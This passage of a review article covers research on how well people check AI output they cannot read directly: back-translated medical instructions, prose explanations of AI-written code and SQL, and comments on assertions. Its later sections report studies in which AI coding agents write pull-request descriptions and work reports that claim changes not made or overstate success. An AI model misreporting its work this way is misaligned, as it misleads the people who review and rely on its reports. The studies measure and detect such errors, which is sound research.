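The group with the label scored higher on the adequate translations, and the group with the back-translation scored higher on the inadequate ones. CWA averages both kinds together, so refusing adequate translations can cancel out the benefit of catching inadequate ones.

A made-up case shows how this works. Suppose that all physicians have a confidence of 3. A physician with back-translations withholds 11 of the 13 inadequate translations, but also 10 of the 15 adequate ones. That makes 16 right decisions and 12 wrong ones, and a score of

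$$100 \times \frac{16-12}{28} \times \frac{3}{5} \approx 8.6.$$

A colleague with the labels withholds only five of the inadequate translations and two of the adequate ones. That is 18 right decisions and 10 wrong ones, for a score of 17.1. The colleague scores twice as high but gives patients eight inadequate translations instead of two.

The back-translation may mainly have made physicians more willing to reject translations. Mehandru and colleagues report confidence-weighted scores for the two kinds of translation, not how often physicians caught bad translations or wrongly rejected good ones, so we can't tell from their article how much of the gain came from suspicion and how much from better judgement. Suspicion would be understandable, because a back-translation tends to look worse than the text it came from. One source sentence began "You were in the hospital because you had a loss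 of consciousness" and added that this happened after a drip was placed. It came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection". Chinese verbs have no tense, so the switch to the present probably happened in the translation back into English, and the quality model gave the Chinese translation its best label.

CWA also treats all mistakes as equally serious, so withholding a harmless sentence about a follow-up appointment counts as much as giving the patient a dangerous one about epilepsy drugs. The physicians were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, so withholding a sentence left the patient without a written reminder. That matters because people forget what they hear in an emergency department, but a wrong dose in writing is worse. Back-translation was therefore more helpful for sentences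 about medicines, despite its score.

However, the physicians with back-translation were less confident about using their tool at work. They rated Google Translate at 1.6 out of 5, while those with the label rated their tool at 2.6. The lower rating may partly reflect sound judgement, because the back-translations had just shown them how badly the system can translate.

### The painkiller sentence

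Back-translation failed on the sentence "Be sure to avoid taking NSAIDs (ibuprofen, naproxen) and Aspirin for pain". Only 31% of the physicians who saw a back-translation made the right decision, hardly more than the 23% who did so with the label. The published table lists the sentence's clinical risk as mild but does not show whether the bilingual physicians judged the translation adequate. The other six sentences all carry a higher risk, and the translation of this one most likely contained an error too. If so, about two thirds of the physicians who read the back-translation would have passed on a faulty translation.

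The article does not print the back-translation, so there are at least two possible reasons. Google Translate may have restored the correct English on the way back, as with "tit for tat". A list of drug names makes this easy, because a system that has seen many such warnings can guess what the sentence should say. Or the error was visible in the English and the physicians thought it too small to matter, which would fit the mild risk rating. The first would be silent repair, and no amount of care on the physicians' part would have helped. The second would be a disagreement about how good a translation has to be. (If the translation was adequate after all, the 31% would mean that most physicians rejected it needlessly.)

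### What the design leaves open

The physicians always did the round without help first, and both rounds used the same 28 sentences. By the second round, they had already thought about every sentence, and practice or boredom may have changed their answers. Some of the rise from 11.2 to 19.6 might therefore have happened without any label. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, since both had the same first round.

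Google Translate produced both the translation and the back-translation. A system that confuses two words in one direction may confuse them again in the other, which would make the back-translation look correct even though the translation is wrong. Using a different system for the back-translation might have exposed more errors, but Mehandru and colleagues did not try this.

They also chose sentences that were likely to be mistranslated, and nearly half of their translations were inadequate. Khoong and colleagues, whose 2019 study they cite, used Google Translate on sentences from discharge instructions and found a risk of significant harm in only 8% of the Chinese translations and 2% of the Spanish ones. When errors are that rare, false alarms matter more, as they do in checking typed data.

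### More confidence, same quality

A back-translation can also reassure people. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to produce messages in Czech or Estonian, such as a special request to a hotel. The participants typed English, watched the translation appear, and could reword their English until they were satisfied. In some tasks they also saw a back-translation, suggested paraphrases, highlights on words the system had probably mistranslated, or a combination of these. Czech and Estonian speakers later rated the translations.

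Back-translation raised the writers' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change the quality of the translations. In general, confidence was only weakly correlated with quality, at 0.14.

The drafts explain part of this. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation meant that the son was being taught as an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Another participant, however, replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" and got a worse translation. When participants had only back-translation to help them, their final translations matched their own English better than those of earlier drafts did, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But they had reworded their English to get there, and it matched the message they were supposed to send less well, by 0.24 points, though the raters may have counted harmless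 rewording as a change of meaning.

The extra confidence was not necessarily over-reliance, because most translations were good (4.19 out of 5 on average) and people who trusted them more were often right. The experiment did not measure how often participants caught bad translations. Their task was to produce a good translation, and although they could skip a message, the quality ratings cover only the messages they finished. The experiment does show that feeling safer after seeing a back-translation is no evidence that the translation is better.

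### Question tables, highlights and explanations

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared back-translation with three newer kinds of help and reported results separately for good and bad translations. Seventy-two English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether Spanish translations of 20 sentences of Covid-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual check first. Bilingual annotators had put ten sentences in each category. As in the physicians' experiment, participants judged each sentence first without help and then again with one kind of help.

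One group saw coloured highlights on Spanish words that an error-detection model had flagged as wrong. The second read a short assessment by the language model Llama 3, the third had a back-translation by Google Translate, and the fourth had a table of questions and answers.

The table uses a method from Ki and colleagues' *AskQE* (2025). A language model writes questions about the English source, then answers them twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. If the source mentions "very mild symptoms" and the back-translation says "severe", one question might be "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" The table would show the two answers side by side, in a colour that marks a mismatch. The reader gets a warning and can see what changed without comparing two whole sentences.

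| Help | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all groups) | 50.9% | 26.7% | 0.64 |
| Error highlights | 54.6% | 24.7% | 0.80 |
| Language model's assessment | 68.1% | 29.1% | 1.02 |
| Back-translation | 62.2% | 19.5% | 1.17 |
| Question table | 68.7% | 15.2% | 1.52 |

The sensitivities follow from the two rates in each row. Back-translation raised the catch rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, so these readers became better at telling good translations from bad ones, not just more suspicious. The language model's assessment exposed more errors than back-translation did, but also caused more false alarms. Highlights helped least because they mark words in a language the reader does not know. One participant complained that the highlights never showed what those words meant.

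The question table had the best results, but its lead over back-translation is doubtful. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the question table group was more accurate from the start. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 76.5%, while the back-translation group's rose from 60.3% to 71.6%, a slightly larger gain. With 18 people in each group, the study is too small to support a firmer conclusion.

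Back-translation was the best help, but the group that used it still missed more than a third of the bad translations. In 91 cases, members of this group correctly rejected a bad translation before they had any help, and in 16 of those they wrongly accepted it after reading the back-translation. With the question table, people made the same switch in 12 of 98 cases.

Suppose these rates applied to 1,000 sentences of which 20 are harmful, the share that Khoong and colleagues found for Spanish. A reader with back-translations would catch about 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag 191 good sentences for a bilingual check. A reader with question tables would catch about 14 and wrongly flag 149. Either method would take much less work than having a bilingual colleague check all 1,000, but six to eight harmful sentences would reach patients.

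Real translations may be harder to check than those in the experiment. Ki and colleagues used human translations with planted errors, mostly changed or missing meaning in otherwise good Spanish. Google Translate carries an error like "severe symptoms" back into English unchanged, so the doctor can see it. Machine translation also produces garbled phrases, like the Portuguese "tit for tat", which back-translation can repair, hiding the error. The question table would not expose these errors either, because it takes its answers from the same back-translation.

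## Code and database queries explained to people who do not read code

A manager who asks a chatbot to analyse sales figures is in much the same position as the doctor who cannot read Chinese. The chatbot writes and runs a program, and the manager sees only a description of what the program did. But the doctor can compare the back-translation with English instructions that should say the same thing, while the manager may have only a single question, such as why sales peak on certain dates, to compare with an answer several paragraphs long. To judge that answer, the manager has to know what a good analysis would contain.

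### Marketing analyses judged from prose alone

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether marketing and sales professionals can do this. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote programs for eight tasks, using 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for a hypothetical TV company. The model revised each program until it ran without error messages, then described the program's methods and results in prose. Virk and Liu checked every description and edited it where necessary to make it faithful, complete and understandable to a lay reader. This largely rules out descriptions that silently corrected the code's errors or introduced new ones. It also means that the survey did not cover mistakes visible only in the code, such as a call to a function that does not exist.

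The first survey had ten participants. All had a degree and used marketing data at work, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. A highlighted note with every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

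Even so, they did not reliably find any of the flaws. Many were noticed by only one person, and some that could have led to a bad business decision were missed by everyone. Spotting a flaw often required no technical knowledge. In one analysis of how best to increase sales, the AI treated the online reach of competitors' advertising as something the company could set. It also considered only values within the range the company had already tried, which ruled out spending more on advertising than before. Nobody objected to this limit, but the request had mentioned "reasonable ranges", so some participants may have thought it sensible.

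The participants could find some technical flaws, since about 72% of the flaws they found involved data science. But they tended to discuss a method in general terms without examining its details. One approved of comparing two prediction models because it seemed "a productive idea". Another wanted more data for testing a model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice. A chief marketing officer complained of having to take the results on trust, without any data or illustration. The description had reported a mean squared error of about 134 million, but most managers would not know how to interpret that figure.

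These readers missed many flaws that were visible in the prose, so people may catch far fewer errors than the two programmers in Yuan and colleagues' bug study judged recognisable. The survey does not show whether the prose helped, because no group saw the results without it. It also cannot give a false-alarm rate, because every analysis had at least one flaw.

### Numbered steps and alternatives

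Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to spot in a paragraph, and that readers accepted them because they could not think of alternatives. For a second survey, they divided new answers to the eight tasks into numbered steps. Each of the 18 participants judged four answers in this form and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. For example, below the step that measured a model's error, the answer listed two other measures.

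The clearest difference was in a pricing task. The AI had to work out how far sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when reading plain prose, eight of nine when reading numbered steps, and only four of nine when reading steps with alternatives. Giving the single price its own step probably made it stand out, while the alternatives surrounded it with technical detail. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical or too concerned with methods.

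With groups this small, a gap as wide as eight of nine against four of nine would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the alternatives had no effect. The pricing flaw was also the only one for which numbered steps made a substantial difference, so it may have been a lucky case. In four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, though not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have encouraged people to think more critically in general, but they call this early evidence.

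### Why omissions are harder to see than wrong steps

In the first survey, participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. Most did not object when the AI explained peaks in sales without considering the season, although anyone in marketing knows that seasons affect sales. In another task, the AI had to create new variables to help predict sales, and nobody named a variable it should have added.

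Readers can check each step in a plain-language explanation of code against what they know. A missing step is harder to spot because a faithful explanation leaves out whatever the program left out. Changing the form exposes the omission only if the translator knows what belongs there. Otherwise, the reader must work out what the analysis needs and notice what is missing.

The pricing flaw was also an omission, since the AI had left out every price but one. It was easier to find because the reader could compare the range specified in the request with the single price in the description. The request about sales peaks did not mention seasons or holidays, so the reader had to supply them from memory or experience.

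AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, created by deleting information from the papers. These reviewers read the papers in their usual form, so translation into prose cannot have caused the misses. Listing what an answer should contain before reading it might help, but neither study tried this.

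### How a query becomes a list of steps

A database query is easier to check in this respect, because the request usually names most of the conditions that the query should contain. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, describe a system called STEPS that explains a query clause by clause. Suppose someone wants the price of the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu:

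```sql
SELECT MIN(price) FROM flight
WHERE origin = 'Los Angeles' AND destination = 'Honolulu';
```

STEPS first parses the query into a tree that represents its grammatical structure, then divides the tree into clauses, here SELECT, FROM and WHERE. Within each clause, it replaces every keyword, name and operator with a phrase according to fixed rules. SELECT becomes "Return", for example, and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on". It joins the phrases into a sentence for each clause. Finally, it puts the sentences in the order in which the database carries out the clauses, which differs from the order in which SQL writes them. The result looks roughly like this:

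1. In table flight.
2. Keep the records where the origin is Los Angeles and the destination is Honolulu.
3. Return the minimum price.

If one query contains another, each gets its own list, and the second list refers to "the result of the first query".

The rules don't use the user's request, so they cannot silently repair the query to fit it. But they also cannot clarify an unclear clause, and would probably put the conditions of the Ohio and Texas query into a single step with the same ambiguous "or" and "and". Someone who doesn't know how databases link their records would also find instructions to combine two tables hard to follow.

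An explanation of a query can expose an error that the query's result hides. In an example from *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018), someone asks for the last year in which a football team played in a certain league. The correct query takes the latest year from the rows that name the league. A wrong one takes the earliest year from the rows with the highest entry in the column for a cup competition. Both return 2004. A user who sees only the answer has no reason to object, but the wrong query may return the wrong year once someone adds another season to the table.

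### What users liked and what helped them

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared three tools for correcting faulty SQL queries written by AI models. Twenty-six people had 45 minutes to correct as many queries as they could. Nine had little or no knowledge of SQL, ten knew its syntax and seven were experienced. For each query, the software randomly let them either edit the SQL only or also use one of the tools. The first tool, DIY, explained the query step by step and showed each step's result on sample data. The second drew the query as a diagram, and the third was a chatbot that asked questions about the query and tried to correct it.

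| Help | Queries corrected | Ranked most useful by | Ranked least useful by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (editing only) | 55% | 7 people | 6 people |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 13 people | 0 people |
| Diagram | 60% | 5 people | 4 people |
| Chatbot | 53% | 1 person | 16 people |

Half the participants ranked the step-by-step explanation first, but they corrected almost exactly as many queries with it as without any help. No difference in accuracy or overall speed was statistically significant.

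Most participants said DIY's explanation helped them find the wrong part of a query. One realised that something was wrong when a step returned no results. But half said the explanation did not help them repair the error. DIY's menus only let them replace one name or value with another, so they had to edit the SQL themselves to add or delete clauses.

They may have been right on both counts. Ning and colleagues measured only whether the final query was correct, so a person who found the error but could not fix it counted as a failure. The study's method may also have made the tools look less useful than they were. When participants ignored the help, the researchers counted the query among those done without help. Experienced users ignored the step-by-step explanation for almost half of their queries, mainly because they could find errors quickly on their own, and this moved some of the easiest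 successes into the group without help. Since every query was wrong, the experiment could not measure false alarms.

### Explanations linked to the data

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on STEPS by linking its explanations to the database. Pointing at a column's name in the explanation highlights that column in the database, and clicking on a step shows the records that remain at that point. Users can also rewrite a wrong step in ordinary English, and the system changes the corresponding clause of the query.

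Thirty university students, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid, DIY and the chatbot. They had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks. Of the queries they considered finished, 85% were correct with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with the chatbot. With SQLucid, students who had never used SQL solved an average of 5.4 tasks and fluent SQL users solved 5.9, so the tool made up for most of the difference in knowledge.

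The remaining finished queries were wrong, but students had accepted them. They made up 15% of finished queries with SQLucid, 33% with DIY and 44% with the chatbot. These shares understate how often students left an error in place when there was one, because the system's first attempt was right in about half the tasks. If that was also true of the finished tasks, and no student broke a correct query, students repaired about 70% of the wrong queries with SQLucid, fewer than 40% with DIY and only about 10% with the chatbot. The true repair rates may be somewhat lower, since students could skip tasks they found too difficult.

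SQLucid clearly worked better than the other two tools, but the comparison does not show that its explanations were the reason. DIY also explained queries step by step, and students using the chatbot had neither the explanation nor the ability to edit it. In a second test, with eight people, Tian and colleagues removed the links to the data and left only the text. Accuracy was 81.6% with the text alone and 84.3% with all features. The links made a bigger difference to speed, raising the number of tasks people finished in ten minutes from 4.9 to 6.4, and confidence also rose. Every version kept the editable text, so the tests do not show how much of the success came from reading the explanation and how much from being able to correct it.

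Another way to check a query is to show people only its results. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that starts with several possible queries for a request and searches for a small set of data on which they give different results. People who cannot program then choose the result that fits the request. Their choices led to the right query 75% of the time, which matched the accuracy of the experts who originally labelled the dataset, and exposed many subtle mistakes in the experts' work. For the Ohio and Texas query, one Ohio customer from 2023 would be enough to tell the two groupings apart. The method works only if the correct query is among the candidates.

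### Quietly wrong queries

In these experiments, people had to repair queries or choose between them. At work, they usually see one answer and have no reason to doubt it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) shows that even people who know SQL can easily miss errors. Ten of them each answered 12 questions with a system based on GPT-4o, and 65 of their 120 answers were wrong. In 34 of those cases, the query had run normally and returned a plausible result.

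One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten submitted a query that matched every name containing "Adam", which gave 39 instead of 21 because it included authors such as Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams. A faithful explanation would say "keep the authors whose name contains Adam", and many readers would see nothing wrong with that, but the list of 39 names would reveal the error.

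Users' satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the recordings clear enough to analyse, users of the system made positive comments during 23 tasks and got 10 of those tasks wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng's main open question was whether users notice when a query is wrong but shows no obvious sign of it. They proposed planting such queries and counting how often people notice, and also studying people who cannot read SQL.

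By December 2026, apparently nobody had published such a measurement. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, watched 16 people work on faulty queries, usually with ChatGPT's help. Half were beginners, but they all knew there was an error to find. They finished 37 of 59 tasks and got 24 right, whereas GPT-5.4 on its own corrected the same queries 90–100% of the time. Another repair tool, *PleaSQLarify* (2026), was tested on only 12 people, all of whom knew some SQL.

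*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) used planted errors to test automatic checks rather than people. Four rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70–90%. The system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself, and it held back at least a third of the correct answers used for comparison. An experiment with people would therefore need genuine errors as well as planted ones, and enough correct queries to count the false alarms, as Ki and colleagues did for translations.

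## Code explained in prose to programmers

Programmers can compare a prose explanation with the code itself, which the marketing managers in Virk and Liu's surveys could not do. AI coding tools routinely supply such explanations as comments in the code, summaries of a change or reports on finished work. These explanations might save programmers effort by spelling out what a line of code does, but they might also persuade them to accept code they have not properly checked.

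### A wrong assertion that looks right

An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. If the statement is false, the program stops with an error. Some researchers want AI models to write assertions so that people can check one line instead of a whole function. This works only if people can tell a right assertion from a wrong one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers could.

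One of their functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. With shorter variable names, the two assertions for it were:

```python
# correct
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))

# incorrect
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The first checks that every element of the result occurs in both lists, and that the result is sorted and free of duplicates. The second rejects some correct results, though it looks like a shorter version of the same check. Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], so the function rightly returns [1]. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps each element that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. Both 1s pass, which gives [1, 1] instead of [1], so the program stops. The condition `count(x) ==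 1` doesn't remove the duplicates because it counts elements in the result, not in the first list, where the duplicates are.

Of the programmers who saw the first assertion, 92% recognised it as correct. Only 10% of those who saw the second recognised it as incorrect. This was the largest gap for any function. For one function the pattern was reversed, with 82% recognising the incorrect assertion and 18% the correct one. Each assertion received about 14 judgements on average, so the figures for single functions are rough.

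The full experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion written by older GPT models. Two thirds of the participants were professional developers. Each participant judged ten assertions and was told to assume that the function was right, so the function and its short description defined the intended behavior. An assertion counted as correct if it accepted every valid result, even if it also accepted invalid ones. For example, the first assertion above would accept an empty list every time.

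Participants caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones, a sensitivity of about 0.6. The English speakers in Ki and colleagues' experiment did just as well, without help, on Spanish sentences they could barely read. The two tasks may not be equally difficult, but the programmers clearly had room to improve. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Experience and skill in Python did not predict accuracy either.

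### Exact, strict, loose and wrong comments

For each assertion, the researchers selected four AI-written comments in English and checked by hand how closely each one matched the code. These were the comments on the correct assertion about the two lists:

| Comment | What it says | How it differs from the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every element is in both lists, and the result is sorted without duplicates | It does not differ |
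| Too strict | The same, but each element also appears exactly once in both lists | Adds a condition |
| Too loose | Every element is in both lists, and the result is sorted | Leaves out the duplicates |
| Wrong | The result contains all the elements that the lists share | Adds one condition and leaves out others |

The wrong comment describes the function's purpose better than the assertion does, because the assertion never checks whether an element is missing. Anyone who relies on the comment will believe that the assertion makes this check.

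Participants saw each assertion with one of the four comments or with none. Before the experiment, Kaufman and colleagues had registered their prediction that comments would help.

| Comparison | Result | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect assertions | 74% and 49% judged rightly | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Accuracy with a comment, even an exact one, and with none | No clear difference | Not significant |
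| Accuracy with too-loose and exact comments | Lower with too-loose comments | Significant (p = 0.037) |
| Accuracy with too-loose comments and with none | 54.3% and 62.7% | Not tested |
| Confidence with too-loose comments and with none | 4.25 and 3.99 out of 5 | Significant (p = 0.005) |
| Time taken with different comments | From 94 seconds with none to 115 with exact ones | Significant (p = 0.022) |

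Exact comments added about 20 seconds per assertion without a measurable gain. But with about 140 judgements for each kind of comment, the experiment could have missed an improvement of five or even ten percentage points.

The evidence that too-loose comments do harm is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The drop from 62.7% to 54.3% was observed but not shown to be statistically significant. The significant difference was between too-loose and exact comments, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 27. Kaufman and colleagues made several such comparisons without correcting for their number. The evidence that too-loose comments raised confidence is stronger, though the increase was only a quarter of a point.

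A comment that is too loose can also hide an error, as silent repair does. Every incorrect assertion in the experiment rejected at least one valid result, so each contained a condition that didn't belong or didn't work as intended. If the comment omits that condition, it describes an assertion with nothing wrong with it.

### Comparing clauses and looking for counterexamples

To find out why people missed so many errors, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five functions. All the assertions came with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 responses, the programmers read the English first and then looked for the same behaviour in the code.

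Participants often took each requirement in the description and looked for a matching part of the assertion. This works well if a requirement is missing. One participant noticed at once that an assertion never checked whether the numbers were integers. But in the incorrect assertion about the two lists, every requirement seems to have a match: `sorted` for the order, `x in b` for the shared elements and `count(x) == 1` for the absence of duplicates. The error is in how these parts work together. An exact comment would list the same parts in English, giving the reader more clauses that seem to match, which may be why such comments helped so little.

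Trying the assertion on the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would have exposed the error, but people seldom looked for a counterexample until they suspected an error. They judged an assertion incorrect in 29 responses and worked through a failing example in 18 of these. In 14 of the 18, they used the example to confirm an error they already suspected. This is consistent with the main experiment, in which participants took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

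Participants in the think-aloud study relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 responses, and those 12 included seven of the study's 11 wrong answers. The study had ten participants, and its functions were chosen mostly for their extreme results, so the observations may help explain why people miss errors but cannot show how common each reason is.

Programmers say they rely on working through examples when they review AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about the evidence they need before approving a change. For AI-written changes, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough, compared with 29% for changes written by people. These are self-reports, and if the respondents behave like the think-aloud participants, they will often look for critical cases only after the code begins to look wrong.

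### More comments, more trust

Other experiments show that prose makes AI-written code more persuasive. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers tried to solve a problem in JavaScript, then received a solution from ChatGPT and could revise their own. Half of ChatGPT's solutions had comments. Programmers copied significantly more of the AI's code when it had comments, and this did not depend on their expertise. All of ChatGPT's solutions were correct, so the experiment does not show whether comments would make people copy faulty code too.

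The same gap limits the experiment in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-four participants decided whether to accept or reject nine real changes to a collection of Python programs. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change. Participants saw three changes with the recommendation alone, three with a list of reasons, and three with the reasons and further explanations linked to highlighted code.

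| What participants saw | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and linked explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

Two differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted the AI more when it gave full explanations than when it gave only a recommendation, and they agreed with it more often when it gave reasons than when it gave none.

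The AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so agreeing with it was always the right answer. The 89% may reflect good judgement or a tendency to follow any recommendation that comes with plausible reasons. Researchers would have to include wrong recommendations to distinguish the two, as Gao and colleagues suggest for a later study. A faulty shuffling procedure also paired some changes with one kind of help more often than with others, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves.

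Participants' comments suggest that detailed explanations can help people question an AI's reasoning. Every response that did so came from a task with the full explanations. One participant noticed that the AI's argument contradicted its recommendation. In this experiment, objecting to the AI meant getting the answer wrong, but questioning its reasoning in the same way could expose a bad recommendation.

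### Descriptions that do not match the change

Kaufman and colleagues deliberately included misleading comments in their experiment. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined how often AI agents write misleading descriptions in real projects. The study covered 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. Each pull request proposes a change to shared code and describes it for the people who decide whether to accept it. In 406 pull requests (1.7%), the description clearly did not match the change.

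The true share is probably higher. The figure comes from a simple score based on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. On 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, the score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. The researchers also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22% it left out significant ones.

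Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. This gap is only weak evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions, because 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 3% of those. Many were probably unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". For another agent, Cursor, the acceptance rates were much closer, at 68% for mismatched pull requests and 73% for the others.

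People write poor descriptions too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that agents' descriptions resembled their changes slightly more closely than human descriptions did. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents are better at describing the individual steps of a change, while people are better at summarising the whole. Both comparisons measured text similarity, and a description that falsely claims a fix can still use wording that matches the change. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity measure on their hand-labelled examples, it was right about only 8% of the examples it flagged.

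### False claims about what the code does

Fact-checking individual claims gives much higher error rates. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude wrote entirely on its own, following a user's instructions. Leith split Claude's answers to the user into separate claims, and two AI models checked about 3,900 of them against the code and the project's records. A person re-checked 400 verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in every category.

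Claude's statements of single facts, such as how many tests had passed, were 94% accurate. Its explanations of how existing code worked were 91% accurate, and its diagnoses of problems were 89% accurate. Because most answers contained several claims, between a fifth and a quarter of the answers had at least one error. Claude once said that the program called certain functions "millions of times", although it had counted fewer than 300,000 calls half a minute earlier. In another case, the user could not find a file because it had never existed, but Claude blamed a barrier between its own workspace and the user's.

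The figures come from one project, so they may not apply to other programs or models. But Claude was less reliable in its claims about mechanisms and causes, which are also the hardest to check by glancing at the code.

Errors are also common in the reports that agents write when they finish a task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 of these reports with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This is far higher than the 1.7% of pull requests that were mismatched, partly because the study also counted claims about whether a change worked. The reports came from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, and company projects may differ.

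In a separate collection of claims that users had challenged, 69% of the errors overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported that its repair "ensures tables exist" in a database. It had changed the code as described, but the change did not have the claimed effect. The routine that should have created the tables discarded every command because each began with a comment. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared.

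Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion.

An AI reviewer can find many false claims if it has the records as well as the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that picks out each claim and looks for evidence of the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the sound ones. The same model, given only a general request to find such claims, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 4%. The detector judges whether a report matches the work, so it would pass an accurate description of a faulty program, and the programmer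 would still have to notice the fault.

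## A model's reasoning shown as text, a plan, pseudo-code or a graph

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, a format known as *chain of thought*. The written steps may not be how the model reached its answer, but that matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the solution is right. The bigger problem for that reader is that the reasoning is often a long block of text in which a wrong step is easy to miss.

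Two experiments tested whether showing a model's reasoning in another format makes wrong steps easier to find, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, a graph did best and plain text did worst. In the second, plain steps did best, and people found the wrong step in them more often than in a plan.

### School maths in four forms

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, used word problems from school maths. One asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 50. Suppose a model writes that the room measures 60 by 120 inches, which makes 7,200 square inches, and that a foot has 12 inches, so the area is 600 square feet. The last step is wrong, because a square foot has 144 square inches. As pseudo-code, the same solution might look like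 this:

```
width  = 10 * 6           # inches
length = 20 * 6           # inches
area   = width * length   # square inches
answer = area / 12        # square feet
```

In a graph, arrows would lead from boxes for the width and the length to a box for the area, and from there to the answer. Both forms separate the division from the other steps, which may draw a reader's attention to it. But neither helps a reader who doesn't know the conversion.

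Zhou and colleagues took 450 solutions with a planted error from an existing collection, covering nine kinds of error such as miscalculations, missing steps and wrong units. They added 50 correct solutions. A language model labelled the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and a model then combined the labels with a fixed template for each form. The analysis included 125 students, who each saw ten solutions in one randomly chosen form. The students decided whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

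| Form | Right verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Zhou and colleagues report that all three new forms were significantly better than plain text for verdicts and localisation. The new forms did not differ significantly from each other in verdicts, and no two forms differed significantly in time.

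### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

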